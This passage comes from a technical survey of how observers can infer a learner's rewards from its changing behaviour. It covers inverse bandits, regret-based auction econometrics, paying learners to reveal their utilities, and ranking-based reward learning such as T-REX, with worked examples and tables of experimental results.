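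σ* v⁻¹(q*) − σₐ v⁻¹(qₐ)

The observer doesn't need the rewards to find the standard deviations, which depend only on the number of pulls, the noise in the rewards and the spread of the learner's initial beliefs. If the noise and the initial beliefs both have variance 1 and the arms are independent, then σ = 1/√(1 + N) after N pulls.

Suppose Alice has played the better machine 24 times and the other 8 times, so her standard deviations are 0.20 and 0.33. She now picks the better machine with probability 80%. Bob's conclusion about the rewards should depend on the rule she uses to choose a machine.

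| Alice's rule | Gap she believes in |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.33 |
| v = Φ | 0.45 |
| v = Ψ | 0.58 |

Ψ is another S-shaped function, exp(−(√(x² + 4) − x)²/8), for which the rule has proven regret guarantees. All three are reasonable ways to explore, and Bob gets the right order under each. But if he assumes Ψ and Alice uses Thompson sampling, he overstates the gap by more than three quarters.

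Even with the right rule, the calculation becomes unstable as Alice's choices concentrate on one machine. With v = Φ and the same standard deviations, changing the probability from 80% to 80.9% raises the inferred gap by 0.02, while changing it from 99% to 99.9% raises it by 0.41. With only a hundred plays, Bob could hardly distinguish 99% from 99.9%. The other rules in the family have the same problem, because v⁻¹ goes to minus infinity at 0 and to infinity at 1.

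Petriconi and colleagues therefore count only what they call relevant rounds, in which the learner pulls an arm other than its usual favourite and both arms have a probability above some threshold. A higher threshold makes the estimates more stable but leaves fewer rounds. Their score for the method is the sum of the errors in the relevant rounds divided by the total number of rounds. Their upper bound on this score shrinks as the run gets longer, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean accurate estimates. Once the learner has settled on one arm, few later rounds are relevant, so the score can fall while the average error within relevant rounds, which they also report, stays the same.

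The observer still has to estimate the probabilities, and one pull from each policy isn't enough. In the batched version, the learner keeps its policy fixed for n pulls, and the observer uses each arm's share of the pulls as its estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within

√( ln(2KB/δ) / (2n) )

of the true probability, where B is the number of batches. For four arms, 20,000 pulls and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.09 with batches of 500 and 0.04 with batches of 2,000. The guarantee for the gaps requires a threshold more than twice as large, so with the smaller batches it covers only rounds in which both arms have a probability above 19%. The larger batches give better estimates, but the learner then gets to revise its policy only after every 2,000 pulls.

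In simulations with these numbers of arms and pulls, larger batches generally reduced the errors. Petriconi and colleagues also tried learners that update after every pull, and estimated the probability of choosing each arm from its share of the last 20, 50 or 100 pulls. They have no guarantee for this version because the policy changes within each window, but the errors in the probabilities generally shrank as the learner's policy stabilized.

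In another experiment, the observer knew the exact probabilities but applied the wrong inverse function, Ψ⁻¹, to a learner that used Φ. The error persisted but stayed bounded over 2,000 pulls, which Petriconi and colleagues see as evidence that the method tolerates a moderately wrong rule. The test was mild, because they set the threshold at 40%, which kept both arms' probabilities between 40% and 60%, far from the unstable region. They also kept only runs in which the two rules' probabilities differed by less than 20 percentage points. Even in this range, a small absolute error can be a large share of a small gap. If Alice picked the better machine 60% of the time in the example above, the inferred gap would be 0.20 with Ψ⁻¹ and 0.14 with the correct inverse.

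### True rewards or beliefs about them

In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) describe the true reward as what an agent ought to be optimising, and its beliefs about that reward as what it appears to be optimising. Their method estimates both, and they mainly apply it to allocating donated livers. Policymakers who have issued a new guideline may want to know whether doctors now give more weight to the features it recommends. For that purpose, the doctors' changing beliefs are the right thing to estimate, whether or not they are correct.

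Someone who wants to choose on Alice's behalf needs to know the true payouts, and her beliefs about them can be wrong. If the better machine starts with a run of low payouts, she may think for a while that the other one is better, and a perfect inversion would recover her mistaken belief. Some of these mistakes last a long time, because a learner that gives up on an arm after bad luck collects little new evidence about it. Its estimates for neglected arms therefore tend to be too low.

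Guo and colleagues' lower bound doesn't apply to beliefs, however. The number of plays limits what Alice can know about a machine, and therefore what Bob can learn about it from her, but it doesn't limit how accurately he can infer her opinion of it. In the UCB example, his estimate of 0.27 is accurate to about 0.006 for the gap between her averages, but only to about 0.04 for the gap between the machines' true averages.

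## What can be inferred when the learner is only assumed to have low regret

Bob could estimate the gap between the slot machines because he knew the rule Alice used to choose between them, but observers often don't know the learner's rule. A search company can see every change that advertisers make to their bids, but not the software or guesswork behind the changes. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) assumes only that an advertiser has low regret, whatever its learning rule. This means that over the whole period the advertiser earns nearly as much as it would have with the best single bid, chosen in hindsight.

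Economists had usually assumed that the bidders were in equilibrium, with each making the best reply to the others. A bidder in equilibrium has no regret, so low regret is a weaker assumption. Many learning algorithms also satisfy it without ever converging.

### The values that fit a sequence of bids

Let v be the value of a click to the advertiser. For any fixed bid b', let ΔP(b') be the number of extra clicks per auction that it would have won, compared with the actual bids, and ΔC(b') the extra cost. The advertiser's average regret is at most ε if

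v ΔP(b') ≤ ΔC(b') + ε for every b'

The pairs (v, ε) that pass all these tests make up the rationalizable set. For any given ε, the values of v in the set form an interval. Bids that would have won more clicks set the upper limit, because an advertiser with a very high v should have bid more. Bids that would have won fewer clicks set the lower limit.

Suppose Alice bids for a single advertising slot in ten auctions. The highest bidder wins one click and pays the highest rival bid. Alice bids 3 in the first four auctions, where the highest rival bids are 2, 4, 2 and 6. She then bids 5 in the last six, against 2, 4, 2, 6, 4 and 2. Altogether she wins seven clicks and pays 18. In the table, R is her total regret over the ten auctions.

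| Fixed bid | Clicks | Cost | Condition on v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | v ≥ (18 − R)/7 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | v ≥ (8 − R)/2 |
| 5 | 8 | 22 | v ≤ 4 + R |
| 7 | 10 | 34 | v ≤ (16 + R)/3 |

If Bob allows no regret, the only possible value is 4. If he allows a regret of 1, the value can be anywhere from 3.5 to 5, and if he allows a regret of 2, it can be anywhere from 3 to 6.

Alice's true value could easily be 5. The best strategy in this kind of auction is to bid one's value, and she may have worked that out after four cautious attempts. If so, her regret is 1, because in the second auction she missed a click worth 5 that would have cost her 4. The value with the lowest regret is still 4, since at that value she lost nothing by missing the click. Bob would get the same answer if he shuffled the ten auctions, because regret is a sum and doesn't depend on the order. So the method allows for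 learning, but it doesn't use the direction in which the bids moved.

With N sampled auctions and reasonably smooth click and cost curves, the error in the estimated set shrinks at the rate ((ln N)/N)^(1/3). An equilibrium-based estimate of the value has an error of order N^(−1/3), so dropping the equilibrium assumption increases the error by only a logarithmic factor. More data locate the edges of the set more precisely but don't narrow the interval of possible values, whose width depends on the allowed regret.

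Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine accounts on Microsoft's Bing that changed their bids often. For each advertisement, they looked for the value that gave the smallest regret relative to what the best fixed bid would have earned. In a typical account, about 30% of the advertisements had almost no regret, and the rest had regret spread fairly evenly up to 40%. They interpret the first group as settled and the second as still learning. On average, the advertisers bid about 60% of their estimated value. Bidding below value like this is plausible in the auctions that search engines run, but Microsoft didn't know the true values, so the estimates couldn't be checked.

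### Tests on people with known values

*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) reports an experiment that allowed such a check. In it, 120 people in groups of five bid for advertising slots in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. Each person received a random value per click of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins. Half of the groups used a truthful auction (VCG), in which bidding one's value is always best. The other half used the generalized second-price auction (GSP) common in search advertising, in which bidding less than one's value can be more profitable.

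The bidders' regret fell as they gained experience, but not equally. In the second half of the session, those with the highest value earned within 6% of what their best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest value earned less than half of it. The low-value bidders kept bidding too much, perhaps because sensible bids left them in the worst slots. The values were assigned at random, so differences in skill or education can't explain the gap. This makes the Bing data harder to interpret, since high regret can come from having a low value as well as from inexperience.

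The low-value bidders acted as if clicks were worth more to them than they were, so the minimum-regret method overestimated their values. In the truthful auctions, its typical error was about 40% for the lowest value and 13% for the highest. Its overall error there was 23.4%, the same as from averaging each person's bids. In the second-price auctions, its error was 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two equilibrium methods.

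Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, therefore use the whole regret curve instead of its lowest point. Their estimate is a weighted average of all the candidate values:

v̂ = Σ v exp(−λ regret(v)) / Σ exp(−λ regret(v))

Here regret(v) is the average regret per round that the person would have had if their value were v, and λ sets how unlikely large regrets are. For Alice's ten auctions, with λ = 10 and whole-number values from 0 to 10, the estimate is 4.3. It is above 4 because her regret rises more slowly above 4 than below it, so values of 5 and 6 remain fairly plausible.

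Nisan and Noti tested the method on the auction data and on 108 sessions of two-player games from an earlier experiment by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura. In each game, both players had two actions and played 200 rounds. The researchers hid one payoff at a time and estimated it from how often the players chose each pair of actions. In one session, where the hidden payoff was 10, the equilibrium estimate was 13.7, the minimum-regret estimate was 13 and the quantal-regret estimate was 10.2. The table gives the root-mean-square errors over all sessions, in payoff units for the games and coins for the auctions.

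| Data | Equilibrium | Minimum regret | Quantal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player games | 3.41 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
| Truthful auctions | 6.46 | 6.26 | 4.22 |
| Second-price auctions | 9.73 | 8.02 | 5.09 |

Guessing 33 coins for every bidder would give an error of 8.5. In the second-price auctions, the equilibrium method did worse than this constant guess and minimum regret did barely better. Quantal regret clearly improves on the constant guess. Some of the improvement probably comes from averaging, which pulls extreme estimates towards the middle of the range of candidates. In the games, the candidates ran from 0 to 22, exactly the range of the real payoffs, though Nisan and Noti report good results with wider ranges too. Quantal regret lost its advantage in games where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total, once the estimators were allowed to use that fact.

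Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, compared quantal regret with four equilibrium models that allow for human error, using the same games. Quantal regret had the lowest root-mean-square error, 2.32, but a model in which players respond to a small sample of their opponents' past actions did almost as well, at 2.39. All four of these models came within 3 of the true payoff slightly more often than quantal regret did, though they also made more large errors. They had some advantage because their parameters had been fitted to this same experiment. Still, much of quantal regret's improvement over the standard equilibrium method seems to come from allowing for mistakes at all.

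Many learning rules have low regret, so knowing a bidder's value isn't enough to predict the next bid. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, first estimated each bidder's value with quantal regret, then fitted a learning rule. In their main version, the bid moves in the direction that would have raised the previous hour's profit, and a regression estimates how far it moves. On two weeks of Bing data, this method predicted bids about as well as machine-learning forecasts while the market was stable, and better when it changed. It also predicted bids better than assuming that bidders always make the best reply to the previous hour.

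### What is possible in general

An auction gives the observer a lot of help, because the rules fix everything about the reward except one number. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what is possible when the whole reward function is unknown. In the simplest version there is a single state and K actions with fixed rewards. They consider two kinds of learner:

- A no-regret learner has a total regret of at most f(T) after T rounds, where f(T)/T goes to zero.
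- A Boltzmann learner follows a Boltzmann policy with a fixed β, based on R̂ₜ, its current estimate of the rewards. Its largest error in each round, added up over T rounds, is at most f(T).

In every round, the observer estimates the reward as Rₜ before seeing the learner's next action. This estimate can be scored in three ways. The best-response error is the reward lost by taking the action that looks best under Rₜ. The policy error is the KL divergence between the Boltzmann policies for Rₜ and for the true reward. The reward error is the largest error in the estimated reward of any single action. Under each measure, the observer succeeds if its total error grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that the average error goes to zero.

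| Error measure | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | Possible | Open |
| Policy | Impossible | Open |
| Reward | Impossible | Possible |

The impossibility proof uses a learner that always plays the first action. With two actions, this learner has zero regret whether the rewards are (½, ½) or (1, 0). The observer sees the same actions in both cases, so it must give the same estimates. But the two rewards differ by ½ for each action, so in any round the estimate's errors in the two cases add up to at least ½. Over T rounds they add up to at least T/2, so in one of the cases the total error is at least T/4 and the average error is at least ¼, however large T is. The two rewards also have different Boltzmann policies, so by the same argument the policy error can't be small in both cases.

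This learner is a little artificial, since it would do badly if the second action were better. But even requiring low regret for every possible reward wouldn't let the observer determine the rewards, because an explore-then-commit learner, like the one in the previous section, meets that requirement and can behave identically for (1, 0.9) and (1, 0).

The best-response guarantee is much easier. The observer assigns a reward of 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to all the others. Its preferred action is then always one round behind the learner's, so it loses at most what the learner loses plus 1 for the arbitrary first guess:

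best-response error ≤ 1 + f(T)

If the learner's regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 100, the observer's is at most 101. The observer is imitating the learner and expressing the result as a reward function. It matches the learner's performance without finding out why one action is better than another, or by how much.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state a similar bound, |S| + f(T), for an environment with |S| states, where the observer copies the learner's last action in each state. They justify it with the one-state proof, which doesn't carry over to environments with irreversible mistakes. Suppose the first action leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 in every later round or to a dead end that gives none. A learner that chooses correctly has no regret. But an observer whose arbitrary first guess is wrong ends up in the dead end and loses nearly T in reward, because the paper's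 definition of error follows the observer's own choices from the start.

### Averaging over the learning period

For the Boltzmann learner, the observer can recover the rewards from how often the learner has taken each action. If pₜ(a) is the share of past rounds in which it took action a, the estimate is

Rₜ(a) = (1/β) ( ln pₜ(a) − average of ln pₜ over all actions ) + constant

The choices can't determine the constant, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the observer knows the sum of the rewards. The observer must also know β. In other respects, the formula is the usual inversion of a Boltzmann policy, applied to the whole history as if a single policy had produced it.

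Take the earlier choice among three moves with rewards 2, 1 and 0, and let β = 1. Suppose the learner chooses at random for the first 500 rounds and then knows the rewards. After 1,000 rounds, the estimated gaps are 0.55 and 0.31 instead of 1 and 1. After 10,000 rounds, they are 0.96 and 0.89, because the random period makes up only 5% of the data.

The estimator does not use the order of the actions. It treats learning as noise that fades, so the early rounds only make the estimate worse. An observer who noticed the change after round 500 could discard the early rounds and get the right gaps much sooner.

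With probability at least 1 − δ, the reward error in round t is at most

(2/(βκ)) √( 2 ln(2KT/δ) / (t − 1) ) + f(t − 1) / (κ(t − 1))

once the learner has tried every action. Here κ is the smallest probability of any action, either in the record so far or under the final policy. The first term comes from estimating probabilities from a finite number of choices, and the second from the learner's own errors. If f(t) grows like √t, both terms shrink like 1/√t, apart from a logarithm. The bound is loose, however. In the example, with δ = 0.05, the first term is still about 1.2 after 10,000 rounds, more than the gap between neighbouring rewards. With several states, the same calculation in each state gives Q-values instead of rewards, and the guarantee gives less weight to states that the learner seldom visits.

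As with a soft-optimal expert, the rewards can be recovered because this learner never stops making mistakes. In the example it loses 0.42 per round even when it knows the rewards perfectly, so its regret grows in proportion to T, which means it isn't a no-regret learner.

The two open entries in the table can be partly settled, at least with a single state. If every estimated reward is within e of the truth, then the action that looks best has a true reward within 2e of the highest, and the KL divergence between the policies is at most 2βe. The averaging estimator therefore makes those errors small as well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that the total policy error is of order β√(KT), regardless of how rare the rarest action is, but this rate is still unproved.

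### Paying the learner to reveal its preferences

An observer who can change the incentives is in a better position. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, show how to learn the utilities of any no-regret learner by adding payments to its rewards. (Utility here means the learner's own reward, without the payments.)

Raising the payment for the second action until the learner switches to it can fail, because regret is measured over the learner's whole history. If changing payments have let the learner earn more than any fixed action would have, it can ignore a new incentive for a long time and still have low regret.

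Zhang and colleagues instead set up a contest in which the learner tries to raise its total reward and the observer tries to lower it. The observer starts by paying 1 for each of the m actions. After every round it updates the payments by

pₜ₊₁ = Π( pₜ − ηxₜ )

where xₜ is the vector of the learner's action probabilities, η = √(m/T), and Π moves the result to the nearest payments that lie between 0 and 2 and average 1. Popular actions therefore become less profitable and neglected ones more so. This continues until every action has about the same total of utility and payment, because a learner with low regret would move towards any action that offered more. The average payments then mirror the utilities.

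This separates the two cases that watching alone could not. If the utilities are (½, ½), the payments average about (1, 1). If they are (1, 0), the payments have to reach about (0.5, 1.5) before the second action is as attractive as the first. A learner that kept playing the first action would build up regret as the payment for that action fell.

If the learner's regret is at most C√T, the error in the estimated utilities, up to a common constant, is at most of the order of

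(m/√T) (C + √m)

so an error of ε takes on the order of (m³ + C²m²)/ε² rounds. The √m comes from the observer's own regret in the contest. No method can manage with fewer than C²/(4ε²) rounds, because a learner with that much permitted regret can afford to ignore small differences for that long.

With several learners, each one's utilities depend on what the others do. Zhang and colleagues study one learner at a time and keep the others' actions fixed by sending each a private signal that names an action and paying 2 for obeying it. The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of learners. Ten learners with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions. In *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026), a moderator learns the utilities through recommendations, without payments.

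Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, return to searching for the right payment, and solve the memory problem by giving the learner a new context for every test. To find how far an action falls short of the best one, they pay for that action alone, at one level above their current guess and one below. If the learner takes the action at least three quarters of the time, the payment was high enough to cover the gap, to within a small margin. If the learner takes it at most a quarter of the time, the payment was too low. Frequencies in between are inconclusive, but they choose the two levels so that at least one test gives an answer. Each pair of tests cuts the range of possible gaps by at least a sixth.

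For a single learner this takes on the order of mC²/ε² rounds. With ten actions and C = 1, that is about a hundred times fewer than the earlier bound, ignoring constant factors. Yorulmaz and Başar also extend the method to games with several moves, where the observer sees only the moves the players make. This reduction depends on the learner starting from scratch in each new context. A program can be built to do that, but a person who had been through twenty such tests would probably remember them.

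## Using only the fact that later behaviour is better

The no-regret methods ignore the order of the learner's actions, but another approach uses little else. The observer assumes that the learner mostly improves, and looks for a reward under which its later behaviour is mostly better than its earlier behaviour. The observer does not need to assume a particular learning rule or know the dynamics.

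Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known method of this kind, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. They designed it for demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best, but they also tried ranking a learner's trajectories by when it produced them.

### The loss for one pair

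T-REX assigns a reward r(s) to each state and adds these rewards up along a trajectory τ to get a total R(τ). It doesn't use the actions. If τ₂ ranks above τ₁, the loss for the pair is

−ln [ exp(R(τ₂)) / ( exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂)) ) ]

The fraction is the probability that τ₂ is the better trajectory, according to the same model of comparisons that DPO uses.

Suppose that in an early game Alice captures three pieces and holds the centre for one turn. In a later game she captures one piece and holds the centre for four turns. Bob tries several weights for captures and for turns in the centre:

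| Capture | Centre | Early total | Later total | Probability that later is better | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. From (1, 1), a gradient step of size 0.1 moves them to about (0.95, 1.08) and lowers the loss to 0.23. In the experiments, a neural network replaces the two weights. T-REX also compares snippets of trajectories, so a dozen demonstrations yield thousands of pairs. Using snippets makes the labels noisier, because a good game can contain bad stretches.

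### What the ranking leaves out

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) points out that each ranked pair gives one inequality. Here, the inequality is that three turns in the centre are worth more than two captures. This rules out the zero reward, which fits any expert, but still allows a capture to be worth more than a turn in the centre. The loss also doesn't determine the scale of the reward, because if some weights rank every pair correctly, doubling them always lowers the loss.

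The ranking also discards the size and direction of each change, which LOGEL uses. In the earlier example of a gradient learner, a capture is worth 1, the centre 2 and a pass 0, and a single step is enough to recover these weights. That step makes Alice hold the centre about 3.4 percentage points more often, pass 3.3 points less often and capture 0.1 points less often. If Bob knows only that her new policy is better and that passing is worth nothing, a capture could be worth up to 30 times as much as the centre.

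Even when every ranking is correct, minimising the loss can lead to the wrong best action. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, construct a choice among three actions where only the first has any value. One demonstrator always takes the first action, and two take the second nearly always, say 95% of the time, and the first otherwise. All three rank above a demonstrator who always takes the third. If the rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, the true reward has a loss of 1.65, while giving all the reward to the second action has a loss of only 1.35, because two of the three comparisons favour demonstrators who mostly take that action. The example depends on leaving out comparisons between the demonstrator who always takes the first action and the two who mostly take the second. A full time order would include those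 comparisons, and adding them here restores the right answer.

### Experiments with a learner's checkpoints

Brown and colleagues trained PPO agents on three simulated robots and saved the policy every five updates. They recorded one trajectory from each saved policy, kept only the worst ones, and grouped these into overlapping sets, each including better behaviour than the last. T-REX learned a reward from each set, and a new agent trained on that reward plus the simulator's usual penalty for large actions. The table shows how far the robots travelled.

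| Robot and set | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, time order | Time order ÷ best demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 4.1 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 1.2 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 1.7 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 2.9 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 2.1 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 1.4 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
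| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 0.02 |

With time order alone, the new agent beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases, and it often did about as well as with the true ranking. Time order can't be the main reason for the failure on Ant, since the agent also failed there with the true ranking. The observer did get some help from the true reward, which the experimenters had used to choose the worst trajectories. The demonstrations were also far below what the learner could achieve, since PPO agents trained on the true reward reached 199 on HalfCheetah, 16 on Hopper and 182 on Ant.

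Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 episodes per game from successive checkpoints. They ranked the episodes by score rather than by time. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games, including Breakout (221 to 32) and Beam Rider (3,336 to 1,332). In Hero it scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. These figures come from the best of three training runs, and an observer without the scores couldn't have known which run was best.

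An agent can score highly even when the learned reward is inaccurate. In Q\*bert, the agent scored 32,346, forty times the score of the best demonstration, although the learned reward predicted the scores of unseen games poorly. The agent had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed.

### Mistaking a by-product of practice for the goal

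Suppose Alice's games get longer as she improves, because she no longer loses in the opening. A reward of 1 per move then ranks her games just as well as a reward for winning. More games of the same kind won't help Bob choose between the two rewards, and if he settles on the one for length, he will drag out his games. To tell the rewards apart, he needs a pair of games in which the better one is shorter, such as a quick win and a long defeat, but a learner who improves steadily may never produce such a pair.

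This happened with T-REX in Pong, where the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) examined the problem more closely in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. Their method, Bayesian REX, samples many rewards that fit the rankings instead of choosing one. They used it to evaluate four checkpoints of an agent learning Beam Rider and a policy that never does anything.

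| Policy | Game score | Length in steps | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 481 | 1,373 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| Checkpoint B | 703 | 1,413 | 22.7 | 11.9 |
| Checkpoint C | 1,829 | 2,390 | 45.5 | 24.9 |
| Checkpoint D | 2,587 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557 |

The learned rewards rank the four checkpoints correctly, but rank doing nothing above all of them. On average, an idle step earns about 0.001, compared with 0.019 for a step by checkpoint D, but the idle policy survives until the emulator stops the game, so it collects more reward in total.

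The 5th percentile exposes the idle policy in Beam Rider because the policy's estimated return varies so widely across the sampled rewards. This warning is less reliable in Breakout. A policy that never released the ball had a 5th percentile of 1.0, higher than the weakest checkpoint's 0.5, while a policy that scored 401 points had one of −370. Ranking one game from each of these two policies corrected both estimates. But those rankings had to come from someone who knew the aim of the game, and they can't be derived from a record of the learner's progress.

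Improvement can have by-products other than longer episodes. The robot demonstrators in Giles and Chan's example get quicker with practice, which could give the impression that speed is the aim. In CoinRun, a video game that *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses as an example, the coin is always on the right. If a learner got further each time, an observer couldn't tell whether its goal was to reach the coin or just to go right.

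Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured the damage such confusion does in tasks where robots had to reach a target, feed a patient or scratch a patient's itch. They produced trajectories of varying quality by adding random actions to an expert's policy, ranked them by the true reward and trained reward models on 52,326 pairs.

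| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards ranked new trajectories well but were poor training objectives. In the Reacher data, faster joint movement went with slightly higher reward, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. The trained robot folded its arm and spun much faster than in any demonstration. Under the learned reward, this policy scored 45, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 3. In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached the face from the front, so the model learned to reward movement in that direction. The trained robot continued past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

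Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, helped a lot in Reacher. It didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward also uses. Tien and colleagues also tried trajectories from a learner's successive checkpoints in Reacher, but these did no better than trajectories with added noise.

These results suggest a reason for T-REX's success on the running robots. The robots' true reward is mostly forward speed, which also increases with practice. Tien and colleagues found much less confusion in their models on HalfCheetah once the models had enough pairs, and they attribute this to its simple reward. Reacher's reward instead depends on distance and effort, which may be why T-REX failed there in the comparison by Ramponi and colleagues.

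*DCUR* (2021) tried to use time even more directly. A network learned to predict h(s), how far through a teacher's training a state s had occurred, on a scale from 0 to 1. A student then received a bonus of α(h(s') − h(s)) for moving from s to s', where α sets the size of the bonus. This resembles reward shaping, but shaping requires h to be zero where an episode ends, and here it needn't be. Over an episode the bonuses add up to α times the change in h from the first state to the last, so they favour policies that end in states typical of late training and can change which policy is best. In a variant without the teacher's rewards, the bonus is the student's only reward, whatever the teacher was trying to achieve. The results were mixed or inconclusive.

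### When later behaviour isn't better

T-REX can cope with some wrong rankings. When Brown and colleagues randomly swapped neighbouring trajectories in the Hopper ranking, performance held up until about 15% of all pairs were in the wrong order. In another test, paid workers compared the Atari demonstrations, and their majority choices were right only 59% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. The trained agent still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. However, Tien and colleagues found that noisy labels led to much worse policies even though accuracy on new pairs stayed high. In a test with about 3% of the labels wrong, using more data seemed to make the policy worse.

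A plateau can easily produce more errors than this. Suppose Alice plays 20 games, which make 190 pairs, and stops improving after the first five. The last 15 games make 105 pairs among themselves, and ranking the games by time puts about half of these, or 28% of all pairs, in the wrong order. In Enduro, a racing game, the learner scored nothing for its first 3,000 updates, so the experimenters took demonstrations only from update 3,100 onwards. An observer who couldn't see the score wouldn't have known where to start. Ramponi and colleagues also left out the first ten updates on the robots because those updates were too noisy.

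Temporary declines are harder to average out because the errors have a common cause. If Alice tries a bad new opening in games 8 to 12 and plays worse than ever, time order wrongly ranks those five games above the seven before them, giving 35 wrong pairs that all favour the new opening. The eight good games that follow give 40 pairs against it, so Bob may still reach the right conclusion. Late exploration is especially misleading because no later games can correct the error. If Alice tries the opening in her last five games, Bob ranks them above all 15 earlier ones. Unlike LOGEL, a time ranking treats every update as an improvement.

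One way round this is to create the ranking artificially. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* clones the demonstrator's policy and adds increasing amounts of random action, assuming that more noise means worse behaviour. This removes plateaus and declines from the ranking, but not by-products, since Tien and colleagues made their trajectories in much the same way.

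### Time order within a single demonstration

Recent work on robots mostly applies the assumption that later is better within a demonstration instead of across a learner's training. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes methods that treat later moments of a successful demonstration as closer to completing the task. *TROFI* (2025) is more similar to T-REX. It learns a reward from a ranked subset of recorded trajectories, then uses that reward to label the whole dataset for training without further interaction.

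Within-demonstration methods need a competent demonstrator. *Rank2Reward* (2024) assumes that the demonstrations are optimal and progress steadily towards the goal. It also warns that an agent can exploit a reward learned from the order of video frames, so it constrains the agent's training. *Rank-Then-Act* (2026) also learns from the order of frames in expert videos, and notes that its scorer sometimes gives high rewards to trajectories that make no progress.

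The assumption can fail even for an expert if progress requires a temporary setback. When Alice sacrifices a piece to set up a win, her position looks worse before it gets better. *Rank-Then-Act* can handle some departures from steady progress, but leaves tasks with many setbacks to future work.

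## How much successive updates reveal about an unchanging reward

To find the most that changes in Alice's policy can reveal about her reward, suppose Bob knows her policies exactly, along with the rule she uses to update them. If he still can't determine something about her reward, a better algorithm won't help.

### One update compared with a finished policy

Alice repeatedly chooses among three arms with average rewards 3, 2 and 0. She has a softmax policy, which is a Boltzmann rule applied to one score per arm. At the moment she picks the arms with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so she earns 1.5 on average. If she follows the exact gradient of her expected reward with step size η, each score changes by

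η π(a) ( r(a) − average reward )

which is the form that Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, use to study how fast such learners improve. With η = 1, her next step looks like this:

| Arm | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Change in score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.104 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.725 |
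| 3 | 0 | 0.30 | −1.5 | −0.45 | 0.171 |

Bob divides each change in score by the arm's old probability and gets the advantages, which are the rewards minus 1.5. He now knows that arm 1 is better than arm 2 by 1, and that arm 2 is better than arm 3 by 2. He can also work this out from the probabilities alone, without seeing the scores. The logarithms of the probabilities change by 0.04, 0.19 and −0.56, each 0.11 less than the change in that arm's score. Since the changes in score always add up to zero, he can work out the 0.11 and add it back.

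Without the division he would rank arm 2 first, because Alice's choices shift mostly towards it.

Bob can learn more about Alice's rewards from one early update than from her perfect final policy. If he waited until she had finished learning, he would see her pick arm 1 every time, which fits rewards of (3, 2, 0), (3, 0, 2) and (3, 2.99, −50) equally well.

This comparison favors the update because it uses an expert who never makes mistakes. A soft-optimal expert with α = 1, who chooses the arms with probabilities 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, also reveals both gaps. Skalse and colleagues proved that this equivalence holds generally. Any one policy's advantages in every state determine the reward up to shaping, and so does a Boltzmann policy.

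| What Bob knows exactly | In the three-arm example | With several states |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic optimal policy | Arm 1 is best | An optimal action in each state |
| Soft-optimal policy, α known | Both gaps | Reward up to shaping |
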